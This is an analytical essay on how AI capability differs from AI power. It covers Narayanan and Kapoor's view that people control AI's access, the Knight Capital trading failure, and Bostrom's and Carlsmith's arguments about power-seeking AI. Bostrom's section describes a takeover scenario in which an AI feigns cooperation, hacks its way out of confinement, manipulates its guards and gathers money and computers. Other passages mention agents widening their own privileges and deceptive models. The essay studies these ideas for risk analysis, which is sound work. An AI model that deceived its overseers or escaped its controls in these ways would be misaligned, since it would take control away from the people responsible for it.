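# Intrinsic capability versus environmental power in AI risk analysis

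## What capability, access and power mean

Capability and power are separate quantities in the study of AI risk, though everyday talk of "powerful AI" conflates them. A system's capability is what it can do under good conditions, with good instructions and enough resources. Its power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on its capability, what it is connected to, and whether it is allowed to use those connections. A language model may be able to write a valid order to sell a million shares, but the order can't affect the market until it reaches a broker. Developers shape a model's capability when they train it, while the firms, administrators and users who adopt it decide much of what it can access.

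### The terms

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, which may differ greatly from what it achieves in ordinary use. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) similarly propose, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model has the capability to do a task just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they leave open how far a model is an agent.

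Any such definition needs a view on where the model ends. The core of a large language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. Harding and Sharadin count only this function as the model. They treat the software that cuts text into tokens, the content filters, the developer's hidden instructions and the plug-ins as background conditions. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, instead takes the AI system as its unit. The system includes standing instructions and any database the model consults, because these change what it can do. For example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may acquire some if a developer puts the manual for a hacking tool into the instructions. Both boundaries are defensible, but the same test result can support different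 claims depending on which one an evaluator uses.

Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use, as opposed to what it could do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which usually refused requests for harmful content. Users who "jailbroke" it with prompts that bypassed the refusals showed that it could still produce such content.

Propensity also affects success, but differently from ability. In the usual statistical models of testing, more ability always raises the chance of a right answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead models success as most likely when propensity falls within a band. One of its test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best choice, and a system can miss it by being too reckless or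 too timid. On the paper's scale of risk aversion, the chance of success is about one half at −3 and at 1, and peaks in between. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) later extended the method to more traits. The method includes using prompts to move a model up or down the scale, so whoever writes the prompt has some control over propensity.

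Evaluators want to measure both capability and propensity, because capability affects which harms are possible and propensity affects how likely they are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this argument, but also says that tests available at the time could not rule out a given harmful capability.

Stix and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors and set three "extrinsic" ones beside them:

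- Access, for which they and many others use the word "affordances", covers the tools, resources and channels through which a system can affect the world.
- A permission is an authorisation to use that access in a given way. A system might have a connection to a social media site and permission to read posts there, but no permission to publish any.
- The deployment context is the use together with the setting. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and one that helps to select targets both work for the military, at very different stakes.

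Power is the ability to change one's surroundings. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define it similarly. Political philosophers distinguish "power to", the ability to bring things about, from "power over", which one party has over another. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies both to AI and concentrates on power over people. Work on AI agents mostly concerns "power to". AI agents are systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction between steps.

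### From a model's output to an effect

A language model produces text, and other software has to turn that text into action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's model Claude, describes how this happens. The programmer gives the model a list of available operations and the format for requesting each one. To send an email, for example, the model outputs a structured request that names the email operation and supplies the address and message. The programmer's code or Anthropic's servers then carry out the operation and return the result, and the model continues from there. "The model never runs anything on its own," the guide says. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for its models.

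So there is a point between the request and the act where people can install a check, a limit or a refusal. Sharkey and colleagues place this point in a longer chain. Training produces a system's capabilities and propensities; these combine with the access available to it to produce behaviour; and behaviour has effects on the world. They also split capability according to how much access an evaluator assumes:

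| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability | What the system could do given any access at all | A chatbot whose files sit in storage, switched off, can still in this sense hold a conversation |
| Contextual capability | What it can do now, with its present access | A system with no internet connection cannot browse the web, however good it would be at it |
| Reachable capability | What it can do now, plus what it could do with access it can obtain from here | A model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers can find a calculator online |

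More access increases the other two but doesn't change absolute capability. In practice, capability and access are harder to separate, because developers train models for the tools they expect them to use. According to Anthropic's guide, the company has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Some of a model's skill is therefore specific to the kind of access it was trained with.

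### One model in three settings

Suppose that the model stays the same throughout, with no retraining, and only its surroundings change.

At first, the model only answers questions in a chat window. It can already draft a letter to a supplier, plan a website and write the code for it, but it can affect the world only through what the person reading its answers believes and does. The effect may still be large, since the reader can paste the code straight into a working server. The company that offers the chat window chose not to give the model any tools, and the reader decides each time whether to act.

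Suppose a firm now connects the same model to its email. The model writes no better than before, but if it writes a message promising a customer a refund, the message can now reach the customer, who may take it as the firm's word. What the model can do with the email account depends on its permissions. Google lists separate Gmail permissions for viewing messages and sending them, and the broadest permission also lets a program delete messages permanently, bypassing the trash. The programmer chooses which permissions to request, and a user approves them at installation. Google urges programmers to request as little access as they can. It restricts reading more strictly than sending because it classifies permissions by how much private data they expose. Someone worried about what an agent might do to outsiders would probably restrict sending more strictly.

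Finally the model gets a means of payment and a cloud account, which lets it rent computers over the internet. It could already write software and explain how to put it online, and now it can do so itself and pay for it. This kind of access is an ordinary commercial product. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, announced that coding agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, register web domains and launch applications. The agent chooses services from a catalogue. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user has none and returns a digital key. Stripe supplies a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to approve some steps.

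In this last setting, the user, Cloudflare and Stripe all helped decide what the agent can change. The user signed in and linked a means of payment, and Cloudflare and Stripe designed a process with few human steps. Stripe also set the default spending limit at $100 a month with any one provider, so an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without exceeding it. The agent now makes some of the choices, since the user need not know which services exist. Stix and colleagues single out this kind of access because a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or widen its own privileges. Unlike an email account, which is useful mainly for sending and receiving messages, a cloud account with a budget lets the agent buy further access, so it adds more to reachable capability than its first use suggests.

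Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a rough way to grade such differences. They grade an agent's "efficacy", which depends on how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. The grades run from E.0, for a system that can only observe, to E.5, for one with near-total control in the physical world. An agent with slight influence over physical things scores E.3, the same as an agent with moderate influence that works only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools, as the three settings illustrate. The scheme fits the chat window well but the cloud account badly, because it classes environments as simulated, physical or "mediated" by human beings, and an agent that buys a domain needs no human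 go-between and handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scheme as a first heuristic that needs refinement, and other researchers have tried mathematical measures of influence.

### A weak program with large access

A system with limited capability can also have a lot of power. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had an automated program called SMARS that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program had no general intelligence, but it accounted for one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

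The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the US securities regulator's findings on what happened. Knight stopped using one function of the program in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the component that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading on them, with no working count to stop it. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than ten per cent. Knight lost over $460 million.

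The program caused the damage because it could not keep count. A slightly more capable version would have filled the 212 orders and stopped. The mistake was so expensive because the program had direct access to the market without effective safeguards. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked the limit to any control that could block an order. Its systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

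For risk analysis, a broad meaning of power that includes unintended effects is more useful, because the losses were real whatever anyone intended. If power means only the ability to get what one wants, one could say the router had none, since it had no wants and nobody wanted the result. The router could use its access only to trade, not to obtain more access, so the case does not show what a very capable system might do from a modest starting point.

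### Different uses of the word "capability"

Some researchers include access in their definition of capability. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, present the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, a method from Singapore for organisations that govern AI agents. They define "capabilities" as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. Their list includes planning and conversation, which Stix and colleagues would also call capabilities, but also "business transactions" and "internet and search access". They focus on actions instead of tools because many different search tools allow the same action, and a single connector to a code repository allows many actions, so a rulebook organised by tool would be long and soon out of date.

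The two vocabularies give opposite answers on whether the model in the example gained a capability when the firm connected its email. In Khoo and colleagues' terms, the system did. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the model's absolute capability stayed the same and its contextual capability grew. Khoo and colleagues also use "affordance" differently, applying it to an agent's components, including the language model itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) falls between the two, separating "inherent" capabilities that belong to the AI from "extrinsic" ones that it acquires through external tools. A claim that risk rises with capability can therefore refer to better models or to better-connected ones, depending on how the author defines capability.

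### The question in dispute

Views differ on which of these quantities risk analysis should follow. One view is that power matters most and comes mainly from tools and institutions that people control. Another is that enough capability leads to power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points to humans, whose cognitive abilities, combined with the culture and technology they inherit and create, let them transform the world. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with deployment context, access and permissions, because policymakers can act on those now, while researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and at what level.

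## The view that power comes from tools and institutions, not intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people decide how much power AI has. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to change the economy about as deeply as those did, over decades, while remaining a tool under human control. They describe this as a worldview, part prediction and part recommendation. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis.

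### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that intelligence would be the wrong thing to measure even if it could be measured well. They object to a chart that people who worry about superintelligence often draw, which ranks species by intelligence and shows AI climbing past humans. In their view, intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species and can't be measured on a single scale.

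Narayanan and Kapoor use human history to argue that a huge gain in power does not require a huge gain in brainpower. Modern people differ very little in biology from their ancestors before technology, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological ones.

Tools alone were not enough either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

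Narayanan and Kapoor think human intelligence is special because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own", with AI as the latest example. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. They grant that chess is an exception, because speed matters so much that a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. But they think few real tasks resemble chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. When a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in control of the whole system.

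If this is right, people decide how much power an AI system has. Narayanan and Kapoor put this most clearly in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence. They call capability "an intrinsic property of an AI system" and power "a matter of how we design the environment". Their example is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then moves on to taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. An evaluator can test whether a system can prove the theorems and write the novels, but the system can order materials only if someone has connected it to a supplier. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no AI system can do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people,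 which they think society shouldn't and won't allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor reason that rising capability may give AI systems more power, and that enough power may lead to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they want to stop it from turning into catastrophic power. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system will have acceptable goals. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a startling new model is no evidence against their view, because they never claimed that models would stop improving. Benchmark scores can't confirm their view either. The relevant evidence is what people connect these models to and whether the limits on them hold.

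### Limits outside the system

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". A gain in capability affects society only through a long series of steps, and individuals, firms or governments can influence what happens at each one. They also write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", which means a system can't remove those limits by improving its own design.

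Proponents of this view point out that testing a drug requires trials on people, and that learning whether an economic policy works may require trying it on an economy. An organisation's staff have never written down much of what they know, so a model can't learn it by reading. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and data, but it took over two decades because developers could not safely put more cars on the road until the previous round had gone well. Institutions have also failed to replace the mid-twentieth-century technology that still runs air traffic control, although its drawbacks are obvious and better technology exists.

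The phrase "are (and should be)" covers limits of very different strength. A two-year drug trial takes two years no matter how clever the system that designed the drug is, but a rule that an agent may not spend money without approval lasts only as long as people keep it in place.

External limits are also why Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Many researchers regard this as the most likely route to superintelligence. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' technical design, so a better design won't remove them. Faster research would produce better models sooner, but patients, legislatures and factories would still move at their usual speed. They also doubted that the research itself would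 accelerate uncontrollably. AI development already relied heavily on AI, so they expected the automated share to grow gradually, limited by the cost of computing, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to cluster around popular ideas.

In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement now looks weaker than the argument about bottlenecks. By 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treated AI that fully builds its own successors as a serious prospect and said it might increase the risk of people losing control. But one can expect models to improve themselves rapidly and still doubt that society will change at the same rate. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* draws this distinction and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer external barriers than people often assume. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026)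 accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor have hedged their position. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they allowed that self-improvement might bring unbounded speedups in AI methods, and they called for early warning systems. In a footnote to the guide, they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This fits awkwardly with the main text, because if the important limits lie outside the system, improving the system should not change them. The concession makes sense only if a sufficiently improved system could get round some of those limits, or if its arrival would show that AI development never needed so much slow contact with the real world.

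The external limits may also be less firm than they look, and some may be partly internal. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the writer Scott Alexander, replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the two decades may be due less to external limits than to how inefficiently the systems learned. Other limits apply only to some users. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can rely on a new tool, but a criminal doesn't. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. They said their argument about misuse had always rested on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society prepares. So even if all the evidence that AI spreads slowly through the economy is correct, it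 does little to show that misuse will be slow.

### Control without relying on alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't even seem particularly hard. They reject the idea of leaving safety decisions to the AI. They are nearly as sceptical of having a person approve every action, since the person either ends up as a rubber stamp or loses business to a less careful competitor. The methods they prefer come mostly from cybersecurity and engineering:

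- Auditing means assessing a system before deployment, and again at intervals, to find out whether it does what it should.
- Monitoring means watching it in operation, so that people can step in when its behaviour departs from what they expect.
- Least privilege means giving it only the access its task needs.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold.

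They add formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), actions that people can undo, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

Several of these safeguards work even when no one knows why a system is misbehaving. A working circuit breaker would have cut Knight Capital's losses whether the cause was old code, a hacker or a system with goals of its own.

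Their main argument against relying on alignment is that a model often has too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose someone wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password. The attacker might ask a model to collect facts from public profiles, then to pick out people who reveal a lot about themselves, then to write a friendly, persuasive email. A marketing department could make the same requests. Only the attacker's own software, which the model can't access, combines the steps into an attack. A model trained to refuse these requests would also refuse them when they came from the marketing department.

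A developer could give the model more information about its users, perhaps including their search history, to help it judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this violates the principle of least privilege and creates a new way for private data to leak. A safety policy that gives the model more data and more authority to decide also gives it more power, which they set out to limit. This is one of their best points, and it holds even for someone who worries much more about superintelligence than they do.

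The email example concerns misuse, though, and doesn't carry over to a system that is itself pursuing the wrong goal. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the way organisations extend trust. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. That answer works well for a system that misunderstands instructions, but less well for one that behaves during testing and changes later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

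In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with their best-known opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that evaluations often fail to catch misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about how long such precautions would work. The *AI 2027* side expects controls other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. If tests can miss misalignment, a good record in small jobs is weak evidence that a system is safe to trust with a large one, so safety depends more on limiting the system's access.

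### Intelligence as a resource

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, also thinks that people can keep advanced AI manageable, but argues from the nature of intelligence. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and says that the word covers two abilities. People call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and adults intelligent because of what they can do. The two abilities normally go together in people, although an adult with a certain kind of amnesia may keep great expertise and learn nothing new. AI developers typically separate them by training and testing a system before deploying it, so a system can be extremely capable without rewriting itself as it works.

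Drexler also doubts that AI has to be a single entity. Developers can run millions of copies of a model, have it delegate tasks to other models, or combine a vision model with a vehicle controller. He sees these systems as a pool of resources and sees no sign that they will merge into one being. Self-improvement also looks less exotic on this view, because AI research is a collection of tasks, and AI performs more and more of them without improving any "self".

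Drexler concedes more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, whereas he allows for AI at a superintelligent level and says only that it need not take the form of a wilful agent. His argument could therefore hold even if they are wrong about the limits of AI's abilities. Its weak point is that AI may still take that form even if it need not. Drexler admits in a footnote that powerful agents are possible and will pose security problems, but thinks their value is "surprisingly small", because other arrangements are equally capable and easier to manage. Companies evidently see more value in agents than that, since Cloudflare has built a service that lets them open accounts and buy subscriptions. Drexler's picture still fits a coding agent that stops after one job fairly well, but it fits an agent with a budget and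 a goal that lasts for months much less well.

### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, compare AI with institutions instead of machines. They developed the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which describes large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They extended it in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. In their view, anyone who expects large models to become agents with their own motives misunderstands what kind of thing the models are.

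They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, such as a market, a bureaucracy or democracy. They follow Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, in arguing that the world is too complicated for people's limited ability to process information. Institutions help by producing "coarse-grainings", summaries that leave out most of the detail. Censuses and prices are examples; a price lets a buyer act without knowing how the product was made. They describe a large language model as a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, which people can use by making requests in ordinary language. On this view, its users are dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text, although they seem to be dealing only with a machine.

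Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss power as the ability to bring things about, while Farrell and Shalizi focus more on the power that some groups hold over others. Every summary loses information, and the loss affects some people more than others. Developers who train a statistical model for good average performance accept worse performance in rare situations, so the model may work badly for people who belong to a small group or whose like produced little of its training text. It may also give no sign that its output is unreliable in these cases. If a benefits office used such a model to sort claims, an applicant with unusual circumstances could lose out, even though the model had no goals of its own and worked as its designers intended.

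The comparison with institutions supports the idea that power lies in social arrangements, but it is less reassuring about control. A market has no intentions, and nobody is in charge of it. Farrell and Shalizi describe markets and bureaucracies as regularly indifferent, and sometimes hostile, to particular people. A technology can evidently have no goals and still be very hard for the people it affects to direct. Classing models with institutions also doesn't settle what happens when someone builds an agent around a model. Even if the model is only a summary of human writing, a program can use it to decide how to spend money and then carry out the decision.

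### Whether AI has to remain a tool

It is well established that people gained power through tools. But it doesn't follow that AI will be one more tool with as much power as people give it, which is the conclusion of the historical argument.

Human biology hardly changed over the period in question, so the history shows that better tools can increase power enormously while brains stay the same. It can't show how much the brains contributed, because that would require comparing creatures that differ in intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons between species as ill-defined. That may be a fair objection to the measure, but it leaves open how much intelligence contributes to power.

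Earlier tools also couldn't pick up tools of their own, but AI agents can do something like this. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent successor to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. They say language models by themselves are mediocre at chess at best, but this system would play better than any human because it would download and run a chess engine. They think people became powerful in the same way, by taking capable tools and making the tools' abilities their own. If that explanation works for people, it should also work for an AI system, as far as its access allows. The history of technology gives no reason to assume that only people will ever gain power this way.

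Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that somebody has to give the system an internet connection and permission to run code. That is true, and their argument depends on the premise that people decide what access AI systems have and that those decisions hold. The history of electricity and factories does little to support that premise. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual impacts and continuity with earlier technologies do not imply that AI is normal.

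Their wording is often more careful than the slogan. They write that people "can choose" to keep AI a tool, "regardless of capability level", and the guide describes the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. Read this way, they claim that capability alone doesn't force anyone to give up control. That is easier to defend than a forecast that people will keep control, but less reassuring. In the *Common Ground* statement, they accept that things "would not be normal at all" if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, meaning systems that learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They don't expect it so soon, because they think it can't be developed in a laboratory and would need a long period of feedback from the real world. Their confidence that AI will remain a tool therefore depends partly on their expectation that the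 most autonomous systems will arrive slowly.

The premise about access can fail in two ways. First, people may give AI too much access because a competitor already has or because checking its work is tedious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense, and they expect regulation to fill the gaps, but they also describe letting AI do larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation". Second, a system may gain access that nobody meant to give it, by finding a flaw in its restrictions or persuading someone to lift them. A careful firm can reduce both dangers in its own deployments, but it can't control the permissions other firms grant, and an agent that escapes from a careless firm could cause harm well beyond it.

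## The view that enough capability brings power with it

Many researchers who worry about superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable system to gain access that nobody meant to give it. They accept that a program can't change anything until something connects it to the world. But a more capable system is better at finding flaws in restrictions, earning money and persuading people, so limits that hold a weaker system may not hold it.

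### Six skills that lead to control of resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thinks humans dominate the Earth mainly because their brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. These faculties let people pass on culture efficiently, so knowledge and technology build up over generations. A system much more intelligent than people could learn and invent faster and plan better, so he expects it to be extremely powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor tell nearly the same history but draw the opposite lesson, stressing the tools people accumulated rather than the faculties that let people accumulate them.

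Bostrom doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence either. If someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore lists six tasks that matter for gaining control, and says that a system which excels at one of them has a "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to this part of the book, explains that he sets the bar very high. A skill counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The six are:

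- Intelligence amplification, which lets a system make itself more intelligent.
- Strategising, which lets it reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents.
- Social manipulation, which lets it recruit human helpers, talk its guards into releasing it and sway governments.
- Hacking, which lets it escape confinement, steal money and take over computers or infrastructure.
- Technology research, which lets it create weapons and surveillance systems.
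- Economic productivity, which earns money to spend on influence, services and hardware.

Most of these skills give a system access to resources, such as computers through hacking, people through manipulation, and money through productive work. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, Bostrom is saying that a system with enough absolute capability has almost unlimited reachable capability. A system can also use one skill to gain the others. If it is good at improving itself, it could acquire social skills it lacked, and if it is good at strategy, it could arrange for its programmers to choose it for improvement.

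Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers build an AI that can improve its own intelligence, at first with a lot of their help. It becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its abilities grow explosively. Then it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative while it gets onto the internet and collects computers and money. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it pursues its goals openly.

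To show how little access this might take, Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. The AI works out how to design proteins that form tiny machines, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The tiny machines then build better ones. According to Bostrom, only designing the proteins and building the better machines require more than human intelligence. He accepts that the system needs some way to act on the physical world, but thinks one accomplice would probably be enough.

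The example still depends heavily on the AI's environment. It requires an internet connection, laboratories that fill the order without questioning it, and a kind of manufacturing that nobody has yet achieved. Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on such details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any person can. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because even if one route is blocked, there might be another.

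His argument about coordination imagines that sixty members of a group of a hundred plan to seize power and shut out the other forty. The sixty have to worry that thirty-five of them will later shut out the remaining twenty-five, and then that twenty will shut out fifteen. Everyone therefore has some reason to respect the existing rules. Nobody designed this restraint on ambitious people, and a single AI agent might escape it because it wouldn't have the same worry. But the argument works only if the AI is one agent with one set of goals, and Drexler doubts that it has to be.

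In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out a weakness in the comparison with animals. Humanity's large gain in power followed a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, while a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be closer. Elephants are presumably cleverer than mice, but they don't control what happens to them. Perhaps intelligence adds little power until it crosses some threshold, such as the ability to pass on culture, and then adds a great deal. Nobody knows whether there is another such threshold above the human level.

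### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He made a similar concession about animals, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. His argument doesn't require an explosion of self-improvement or one AI that dominates the world. Many competing systems could also leave people without power.

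The argument concerns systems with three properties. They have "advanced capability", meaning roughly that they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their model is good enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. The Go-playing system AlphaGo makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

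Carlsmith thinks these properties can supply a motive. Money, computing power and not being switched off help with many goals, so a planner that understands this has a reason to seek them whatever it ultimately wants. Other researchers have tried to state this claim as a theorem. By contrast, Knight Capital's trading program did a lot of damage but wouldn't have resisted anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith makes the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

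He gave each premise a probability, for the period up to 2070, on the assumption that the premises before it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that don't plan this way may do most of the work |
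| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 21% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Earlier, smaller failures would give people warning |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | People may contain the failures |
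| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith treats these numbers as unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The individual figures are useful mainly for showing where he has doubts. If the first two premises are true, so that people can build these systems and badly want to, premises three to five give about a 10% chance (40% × 65% × 40%) that AI takes power from humanity by 2070. On these numbers, capability makes a loss of control possible but far from inevitable.

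Some of the doubts are weaker now than in 2021. Carlsmith thought that planning agents might not be very useful, but Cloudflare and Stripe now build services for agents. That is good evidence of demand for agents that plan, though weaker evidence about strategic awareness.

### What the definition of advanced capability includes

Carlsmith defines advanced capability by tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business or military strategy. Capability usually means only what a system can do under good conditions. Carlsmith's definition also depends on how much power an ability gives, which varies with the society around the system.

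A system able to break into most banks' computers as they were in 2021 could steal much less if the banks replaced their software, even though its skills would be unchanged. Carlsmith acknowledges that the link between skill and power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. He expects advanced systems to operate in a world with much better defences than in 2021, some of them built with AI.

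Carlsmith's definition does not include access, so a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Amodei moved from abilities to connections within one definition. That complaint doesn't apply to Carlsmith, who treats gaining power as a separate step with its own probability. But his definition can still mislead, because it picks out abilities that bring power to people. People already have legal rights, bank accounts and colleagues, and an AI system with the same abilities may have none of these.

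Carlsmith's best argument about access uses the example of Bob, a contractor whom a client can hire safely even though he mainly wants money for himself. The client pays him, keeps him out of the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling Bob's options, meaning what he could do if he tried, and controlling his incentives, meaning what he has reason to do. Both depend on Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without the client knowing, and the law would deter him less if he were better at avoiding detection.

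This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it means some external limits weaken as the system they constrain becomes more capable. These limits include passwords, permissions and spending rules, but not the length of a drug trial.

A system might also gain power without breaking in anywhere. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use the chimpanzees, and every use would give them some influence over the outside world.

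But Carlsmith also takes the obstacles seriously. To make its own chips, a system would need factories that cost billions of dollars, and it would have trouble hiding a large laboratory. Even a system that outperformed every individual might do worse than an organisation of people with good technology. He calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", which differs sharply from Bostrom's remark about brains and hands.

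### The AI Futures Project's reply

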